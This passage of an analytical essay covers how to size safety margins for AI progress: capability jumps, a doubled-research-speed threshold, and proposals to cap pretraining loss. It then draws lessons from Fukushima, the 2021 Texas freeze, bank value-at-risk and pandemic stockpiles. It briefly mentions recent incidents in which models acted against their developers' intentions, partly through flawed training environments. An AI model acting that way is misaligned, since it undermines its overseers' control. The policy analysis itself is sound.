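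The developer would catch such a jump if the estimate of effective compute rose with it. But a change in reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly without adding much computation, and nobody knows in advance how much that change should add to the estimate. Computation is also a poor guide to capability for outsiders. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that people tend to overestimate the number.

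A margin in months of normal progress avoids the conversion. It has to cover the time between tests, the time needed to strengthen the safeguards, and one jump:

margin = s × (test interval + response time) + jump,

where s is the current pace divided by the normal one. With tests every three months, four months to respond and a five-month jump, the margin is 12 months at the normal pace and 19 months at double the pace. Testing every month would reduce the second figure to 15.

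The next jump may also be larger than five months. Anthropic fitted its old trend to eight models, and Mythos Preview is the ninth. If these nine models and the next three are all equally likely to be furthest above the trend, there is a 3 in 12 chance that one of the next three will be further above it than Mythos Preview. The chance is higher if jumps are becoming more common.

Anthropic's later policy relies less on computation and more on how its models affect research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes one threshold, an AI contribution that doubles the pace of progress. To gauge how close it was to this threshold, Anthropic informally polled its technical staff on how much more productive Mythos Preview made them. The 130 voluntary replies averaged about four times.

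Converting that into a pace of progress requires another assumption, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity would have to rise about another tenfold, to 40 times in all, before progress doubled. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain makes progress 1.75 times as fast. If progress is proportional to productivity raised to some power, the power is 0.19 on Anthropic's estimate and 0.40 on Greenblatt's. On Greenblatt's estimate, a productivity gain of less than six times is enough to reach the threshold of doubled progress.

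By August, Anthropic was close to the threshold by its own estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's risk report. The public version stated that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

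A trigger should be observable, and this one is hard to observe. When reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, a company can defend a claim to be above or below the threshold of 2. One remedy is to act when the upper end of the range, rather than the central estimate, reaches the threshold. That would have triggered action earlier, but with more false alarms.

### Limits on pretraining loss

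Another approach is to slow the growth in AI capability that safeguards must handle. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Companies need a common measure to agree on a pace.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to cross a limit on pretraining loss until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gives the right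 token a probability of about 50%. Pachocki expects major new abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which abilities they will be.

Pretraining loss is an appealing measure because nobody has to guess beforehand which dangerous ability to test for. But it gives a very different history of AI from the capability indexes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A model that lowered the loss by 0.05 would represent about 27 months of progress at the old rate and about four months at the new one.

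Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The two models are 26 points apart on Epoch's index, so a limit on loss would have missed nearly three years of progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden acceleration may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but says that OpenAI's test data was small and came from its own code.

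Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) lists the drawbacks with Kaplan's figures.

The limit on pretraining loss doesn't reflect capability gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o scored 127. The limit can even stop a weaker model before a stronger one. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so it would have reached the limit first, even though it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

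Developers could also easily evade the limit by changing training to worsen the loss without making the model less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything so blatant, though some changes would be hard to classify.

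Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan has an interest in opposing the limit, since it would bind Anthropic too, but the scores of GPT-4.5 and o3 support his first objection.

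Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 170. Their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, so a limit of 0.68 would stop only the second. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party could fairly easily make a shared set of test data.

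Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures and add the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each addition covers something that loss misses. But Anthropic and METR had trouble determining whether the research speedup was above or below a factor of 2, so the wider set would be no easier to enforce.

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss as part of a larger scheme, though they think other proposals would work better. Their main concern, besides evasion, is what happens when the limit ends. Companies would keep finding better training methods without using them. If those discoveries continued at the 2026 rate through a six-month limit, developers would have enough of them to lower loss by 0.078, which equals three and a half years of progress at the pre-2026 rate. Lifting the limit all at once could then cause a larger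 jump than any on record. Larsen and colleagues answer that a delay is harmful on balance only if the later catch-up does more harm than the extra time does good, and that developers could lift the limit in stages. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a simpler measure, a temporary ban on improving the most advanced models, including those used only inside companies. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. That would also slow the experiments behind new training methods, so fewer unused discoveries would pile up.

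## How past estimates have fared

Nobody can yet judge how well AI developers have chosen their safety margins. Engineers, bankers and health officials have sized safeguards that later faced the surges they were meant for, and the documents often show what these people knew when they chose the sizes.

### Two nuclear plants and one tsunami

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-east Japan caused a tsunami about 13 m high that hit two nuclear plants on the same coast. Three reactors melted down at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake, but its reactors shut down safely. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency called Onagawa "remarkably undamaged" (IAEA 2012).

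In the 1960s, planners at both plants had drawn almost the same number from the historical record.

| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of the highest tsunami | 3.1 m | about 3 m |
| Height of the ground under the reactors | 10 m (units 1–4), 13 m (units 5–6) | 14.8 m |
| Estimate with the 2002 engineering method | 5.7 m | 13.6 m |
| Tsunami in 2011 | about 13 m | about 13 m |

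The 3.1 m tsunami height in the Fukushima application was measured at a nearby port in 1960, after a tsunami crossed the Pacific from Chile. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) notes that the application gave the height to the nearest millimetre. The earthquake that caused the 1960 tsunami was one of the largest known, but TEPCO did not consider what a similar earthquake would do off Fukushima itself. According to the IAEA, the lack of local records supported the low figure. The company then cut a natural bluff of about 30 m down to 10 m, which made it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater.

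Tohoku Electric had no better measurements. Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), who worked for the company, describe in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* how it consulted a committee with nine outside experts. The experts pointed out that tsunamis like those of 869 and 1611 could be higher at the site than the more recent ones behind the 3 m estimate. Nobody knew how high, but they judged that ground at about 15 m would be enough. Luck played a part, since the company's own comparison of possible site levels had already favoured about 15 m. The 2011 earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, which left it less than a metre above the water.

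The tsunami estimates for Onagawa and Fukushima diverged further in 2002, when Japan's civil engineers published a standard method for calculating tsunami heights. It divided the sea floor off eastern Japan into segments and assigned each one the largest earthquake known there. Off Onagawa, these had magnitudes of 8.3 and 8.6. Off Fukushima, the method assumed no tsunami-causing earthquake along the deep trench, and TEPCO based its estimate on an earthquake of about 7.5 elsewhere. Each segment was judged on such a narrow set of past earthquakes that having none on record counted as evidence of safety. Synolakis and Kânoğlu find it inconceivable that plants so close together had different design earthquakes.

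TEPCO had evidence against its estimate. A 1974 tsunami catalogue rated the 869 tsunami among the strongest on that coast. In 2002, according to TEPCO's own account, a government earthquake body said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 was possible anywhere along the trench. In 2008 the company ran trial calculations on that assumption, which showed the water reaching as high as 15.7 m, according to the risk consultancy Risk Frontiers. In 2011 the water reached 15.5 m. A separate calculation based on the 869 tsunami gave waves of about 9 m. TEPCO also looked for sand from old tsunamis, and accounts differ on whether it found none or only low-lying traces north of the plant. A seismologist on the investigation committee later said that the site had no record of great damage because a high cliff had stood there until the company removed it.

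According to a second account by Risk Frontiers, a former executive said that three colleagues approved tsunami measures in March 2008 and shelved them in July. TEPCO asked the civil engineers to review the method, and in 2009 it used their existing method to estimate a height of 6.1 m. It raised some pump motors. The IAEA found that the company took no interim measures in response to the higher estimates and that the regulator did not require any.

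Whether the executives should have acted is still disputed. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen ($90 billion). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the court considered the 2002 assessment reliable enough to oblige them to act. The High Court reversed the order in June 2025. According to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, it held that the tsunami had not been foreseeable.

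A planner can justify spending a little money without settling whether the assessment was reliable, which the courts were arguing over. Suppose the executives had given the assessment a one in five chance of being right and, if it was right, expected such a wave once in 1,000 years. The average chance is then 1 in 5,000 a year. For a loss of 13 trillion yen, the expected loss from waiting is 2.6 billion yen a year, enough to pay for watertight doors or a generator on higher ground, though perhaps not a new sea wall. Twelve of the plant's thirteen emergency diesel generators failed. The one that survived, possibly because it stood 3 m higher than those at units 1–4, prevented meltdowns at units 5 and 6.

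Three steps went wrong at Fukushima: the record left out the old tsunami, the reference class left out large earthquakes elsewhere, and the company disregarded a high estimate because it was doubtful.

Yokoyama, Nakagawa and Kanno (2024), in *Tsunami PRA for Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant Unit 2*, report that the plant's operator raised its assumed tsunami height from 13.6 m to 23.1 m and built a 29 m wall, even though the plant had withstood the 2011 tsunami. The operator's new calculations include linked earthquakes that nobody has observed. By contrast, planners on the island of Okushiri, in the Sea of Japan, built a 4.5 m wall after a tsunami in 1983, and an 11 m flood went over it ten years later. The replacement wall is 11 m high.

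### Texas, February 2021

In Texas, the extreme weather was on record, but planners misjudged the safeguard. The grid operator, ERCOT, published a winter assessment with an ordinary forecast and an extreme case.

| | Extreme planning case | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | about 67,200 MW | about 76,800 MW (estimated, without cuts) |
| Generation out of service | about 14,000 MW | 34,000 MW on average for over two days |

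In the February 2021 Texas cold snap, demand exceeded the estimate by nearly 10,000 MW and lost generation exceeded it by 20,000 MW, so about two-thirds of the error was on the supply side. At the worst point, the grid operator cut off 20,000 MW of customer demand to prevent a complete collapse. This was part of the largest deliberate cut of its kind in US history, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a staff report from FERC, the federal energy regulator.

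Planners who looked back forty years would have found a worse winter than that of 2021, when the Texas power system failed. FERC's staff found that 1983 had been colder than 2021 on several days in Dallas and Houston, and that 1989 was still Houston's coldest winter on record. Cold weather had also put the power supply at risk in 2011 and 2018.

Better weather estimates would have helped with demand but done much less to prevent power station failures. In 81% of generating unit failures, the air was warmer than the lowest temperature the unit was supposed to withstand. The equipment did not meet the design levels its owners had stated, partly because wind and ice make machinery lose heat faster than still air at the same temperature. Frozen instruments and iced turbine blades were the main problems, and protecting them could have cut the freezing losses in Texas by 67%.

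The failures were also linked. If 100 power stations each have an independent 15% chance of breaking down, the chance that 40 fail together is negligible. In February 2021 one cold front hit all the power stations in Texas, and the gas wells too. Gas production in the state fell by 70% from its January average. Most of the gas facilities FERC's staff surveyed were not on any list of customers to protect, so when the grid operator cut demand to save the grid, it cut power to some of the facilities that supplied the power stations. Power losses of all kinds caused about a fifth of the fall in gas output.

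T&D World's *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event* gives 51,173 MW of lost capacity at the worst moment, including 7,487 MW that was already out of service before the storm. With or without that 7,487 MW, the loss was far beyond the planning case.

After the 2011 freeze, an inquiry had already recommended better protection against cold, but FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, said in 2021 that "those recommendations were not acted on". The failure came after the estimate, when owners had to build to the stated level and someone had to check that they had.

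### Banks' estimates of a bad day

Banks estimate their exposure to market losses every day, which gives far more data than floods do. They usually measure it by value-at-risk. A 99% value-at-risk is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and regulators use it to decide how much capital the bank must hold. A day with a larger loss is called an exception, and *Exceptions to the rule* points out that a bank using the 99% level should expect two or three a year.

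Contreras reports in *Is VAR a useful tool in volatile markets?* that in 2007 and 2008 many banks' losses exceeded their value-at-risk (VaR) estimates far more often than expected. At the Swiss bank UBS, this happened on 29 days in 2007 alone. These estimates were usually based on the last few years of trading, which had been calm. IFLR's *PRIMER* adds that many models relied on the bell curve, which understates large losses, and assumed that a bank could sell its holdings within a fixed number of days, which it could not do when everyone else was selling.

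The best evidence comes from studies of many days at several banks, since they include quiet periods as well as crises. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) found that large banks' estimates were highly conservative before the financial crisis. During it, losses exceeded the estimates too often, and these exceptions came in clusters. In a later version, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) found that the estimates had become too conservative again after the crisis. The banks were therefore holding too much against losses in calm periods and too little during the crisis.

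An average can hide clusters of exceptions, the days when losses exceed a bank's estimate. A bank with no exceptions in four calm years and 13 in the fifth has had 13 in about 1,250 trading days, close to the 1% target, even though its estimate was wrong in all five years. In the 2014 study, the remedy that did best was a type of model that raises its estimate after turbulent days. It had fewer exceptions in the crisis than the banks' own measures, and they did not cluster. Such a model helps a bank that can adjust its reserve overnight, but not someone building a concrete structure.

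A count of exceptions is easy to misread without the expected number for comparison. At the 99% level, 36 banks with 63 trading days each should produce about 23 exceptions a quarter. According to *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, about three dozen US banks had a combined 10 to 30 exceptions a quarter from late 2021 to early 2023, after a year and a half in which the total never went above seven. The article presents the increase as a failure of some models, but the banks as a group were close to the expected number in the turbulent period and far too cautious in the calm one, although a few individual banks may still have had too many exceptions.

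*Exceptions to the rule* concludes that exceptions also could not predict bank failure or distress in the financial crisis. A 99% daily level does not measure how large the loss is on the one day in a hundred that exceeds it, or what happens when many bad days occur in a row.

### Prepared for influenza

Governments that stockpiled for a pandemic before 2020 mostly planned for influenza, and they had historical grounds for doing so. Influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, while the two earlier coronavirus outbreaks, SARS and MERS, had killed fewer than 2,000 people in total.

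Britain's National Risk Register of 2017 allowed for 20,000 to 750,000 deaths in an influenza pandemic, but for only up to 100 from an emerging infectious disease. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, which was well within the influenza range but more than a thousand times the limit for emerging diseases. The country's stockpile followed the influenza plan, so it held antiviral drugs that do not work on a coronavirus. It held no gowns, although the government's advisers had recommended in 2019 that it buy some. In 2024 the official inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A better tail estimate would not have helped much, because the total severity was about right. The planners needed a stockpile that was useful against several kinds of disease.

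In the United States, the problem was too few protective masks in stock, not a low estimate of the need. Officials had calculated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion masks in a year, and in March 2020 they said the country had about 1% of that. The national stockpile had sent out about 85 million such masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the government never fully replaced them.

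### When the safeguard is too large

The 2009 pandemic is also the clearest case of overbuilding. That July, British officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, and by the following March the actual number was 457. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for a population of about 64 million, on the assumption that each person would need two. Fewer than six million people were vaccinated. One dose turned out to be enough for most adults, and many people did not want any. France cancelled about 50 million doses but still had some 44 million left. In the United States, about 40 million of the 162 million doses made for the public expired unused.

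The unused doses are weak evidence that the orders were a mistake. Suppose an unused dose costs $10 and a missing one, in a severe pandemic, costs $490 in illness and lost work. Under the cost-ratio rule, a country should buy the dose if there is more than a 2% chance of needing it. A country that buys when the chance is exactly 2% will, on average, throw the vaccine away 49 times out of 50. A fairer criticism is that the orders were hard to reduce as the evidence changed. By the autumn officials knew that the disease was milder than they had feared.

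People remember underestimates because they end in floods, blackouts and court cases. A sea wall that is two metres too high causes no event to investigate, and its cost is spread over decades. Lists of famous failures therefore make it look as if planners always build too small, and a planner who learns only from them will spend too much on safety margins. The bank studies avoid this bias because they count every day, and they found overestimates in most periods.

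Forecasts about computing and AI have also been both too high and too low. Demand for Anthropic's models in early 2026 exceeded the company's plan, while the steepest extrapolations of DDoS records and of the pace behind Mythos Preview were too high. Forecasts of rare model failures were too high on some tests and too low on others.

### Counting across many places

Records from a thousand river gauges can show whether the method behind their "100-year" levels is sound, though a single gauge's record can't. If every level is correct, 1,000 gauges should record about 300 exceedances in 30 years. If the gauges were independent, chance would typically move that total by about 17 in either direction. But one storm can affect many gauges. If each storm that exceeds a level does so at ten neighbouring gauges, the total comes from about 30 storms and the typical error grows to about 55, which is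 still small enough to detect a doubling of the exceedance rate.

Water can exceed estimated levels more often than expected even if the climate has not changed and the estimates are too low as often as they are too high. Suppose that errors from short records leave half of the 100-year levels so low that the water passes them once in 30 years, and half so high that it passes them once in 300. The average chance is then 1.8% a year instead of 1%, so the count is nearly twice what it should be. A count can also look too good if the analyst tests the levels on the same years used to fit them, since the curve was fitted to match those years.

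Counting how often storms exceed a fixed level over time separates a change in the weather from errors in the original estimate. In 2019 the hydrologist Daniel Wright and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used daily rainfall from hundreds of American gauges to show that storms above the 100-year level had become about 85% more frequent in the eastern United States between 1950 and 2017, and about 50% more frequent in the west. If the chance of such a storm was 1% a year in 1950, an eastern drain built for the 100-year storm now has a 57% chance of going 30 years without an exceedance, compared with the 74% its designer intended.

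Corrections to past estimates can be large, as in Houston. The city had three floods from 2015 to 2017 that people described as 500-year events. In 2018 the US weather agency NOAA recalculated rainfall levels for Texas and raised Houston's 100-year total for a single day from 13 to 18 inches. Under the new estimate, the old 100-year storm was roughly a 25-year storm. NOAA had more years of data and more gauges than before, so the revision combines a better estimate with any real change in the climate.

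### How long a track record takes

The owner of a single safeguard has to wait much longer to learn whether its design level was right. A correct 100-year level has a 74% chance of going 30 years without being exceeded. The chance is 55% for a level that is really exceeded once in 50 years, and 29% for one exceeded once in 25 years, like Houston's old level. Thirty years without an exceedance are therefore only about two and a half times as likely under the correct level as under one exceeded four times as often. A test that detects a rate of 1 in 50 years four times out of five, and raises a false alarm at most one time in twenty, would need about 900 years of data.

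Banks can collect 900 trading days of data in under four years, but even they are slow to detect inaccurate risk estimates. International rules long judged a bank's value-at-risk on one year of data, about 250 days, and treated five or more exceptions (days when losses exceeded the estimate) as a warning sign. A bank whose true exception rate is 2%, twice what it claims, has a 44% chance of recording fewer than five in a year.

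Checking the size of the losses beyond the level is harder still. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) measures how many observations it takes to detect a forecaster who underestimates them. Each day the forecaster states the value-at-risk and the expected shortfall, which is the average loss on days when the loss exceeds the value-at-risk. The test keeps a running score that starts at 1 and is multiplied each day by a factor that averages at most 1 if the forecasts are adequate. The chance that an adequate forecaster's score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. The supervisor can check the score every day and stop as soon as it reaches 20, which an ordinary test with a fixed sample size doesn't allow.

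The table gives the number of observations needed to catch a bad forecaster 80% of the time with a limit of 20. The losses have a moderately heavy tail, with ξ = 0.2.

| Both forecasts, as a share of the true values | 99% level | 99.9% level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,314 | 3,373 |
| 60% | 2,090 | 5,873 |
| 70% | 4,080 | over 6,000 |
| 80% | over 6,000 | not tested |

At 250 trading days a year, collecting 5,873 observations takes more than 23 years, and the forecaster in that row understates the losses by 40%. The simulations stopped at 6,000 observations, so the true figures for entries above 6,000 could be much higher.

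The score grows only on days when the loss exceeds the stated value-at-risk. If the value-at-risk is right and only the losses beyond it are understated, about six such days occur in 6,000 at the 99.9% level. In that case, with the same limit of 20, the test did not reach an 80% detection rate within 6,000 observations, even when the forecaster put the average excess at a fortieth of its true size.

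Oestmann and Dickhaus also tested a mistake that anyone with a short record might make, assuming an exponential tail (ξ = 0) when the truth is ξ = 0.2. If the forecaster gets the scale right and only the shape wrong, catching this error 70% of the time at the 99% level takes 5,311 observations. For yearly floods, that many observations would take longer than recorded history. In practice, a planner will never learn from exceedances alone which of the two tails was right.

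### What can be scored sooner

Estimates of less extreme levels can be checked sooner. Over 30 years, the load should exceed a correct 10-year level about three times, so ten exceedances would suggest that the estimate was too low. If a method gets the 10-year level wrong, there is little reason to trust its estimate of the 1,000-year level. Getting the 10-year level right is less informative, because models that agree closely on that level can differ hugely in the far tail.

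The level should therefore be one where the competing models disagree. In one of Oestmann and Dickhaus's simulations, the forecaster used a bell curve for daily shocks that really had heavier tails. This error was easier to detect at the 99% level than at the 95% level, where exceptions are five times as common but the two curves hardly differ. When the forecaster instead missed that the shocks were lopsided, the error was quicker to detect at the 95% level. With the limit of 20, detecting it 70% of the time took 902 observations at the 95% level and 2,617 at the 99% level. Simulating the rival models beforehand takes little effort and shows which level would separate them fastest.

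Planners can test a method by pooling results from many sites or services that use it. A company with 50 data centres can compare each one's busiest week with the level planners set for it, and a regulator can do the same for every bank or power station. Planners should count one storm, botnet or software fault as a single piece of evidence, however many sites it hits.

A third way to check a team's estimates is to record ordinary forecasts before the outcomes are known. Suppose a team forecasts 20 quantities, such as next quarter's largest attack, the peak load on a holiday or the number of fraud reports in a month. For each one, it states a value that it thinks has a 90% chance of not being exceeded. If the team is well calibrated, about two of the outcomes should exceed the stated values. If its true miss rate is 30%, it has a 76% chance of at least five misses, compared with 4% for a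 well-calibrated team. Twenty quarterly forecasts of one quantity would take five years, but a team that forecasts five separate quantities could finish in one year. The record has to include the date, the exact definition and the model behind each number, so that the team can't reinterpret a forecast afterwards to make it look correct.

Owners can test the strength of a safeguard without waiting for an extreme event. In Texas, power station owners could have compared each stated design temperature with the temperature at which the equipment failed in 2011 and 2018. TEPCO could have asked which rooms would flood if water stood a metre above the ground, regardless of how likely such a flood was. Drills, small surges and deliberate overloads give results within months. An owner who finds that a wall fails below its stated height knows it is too weak, even without a better estimate of sea levels.
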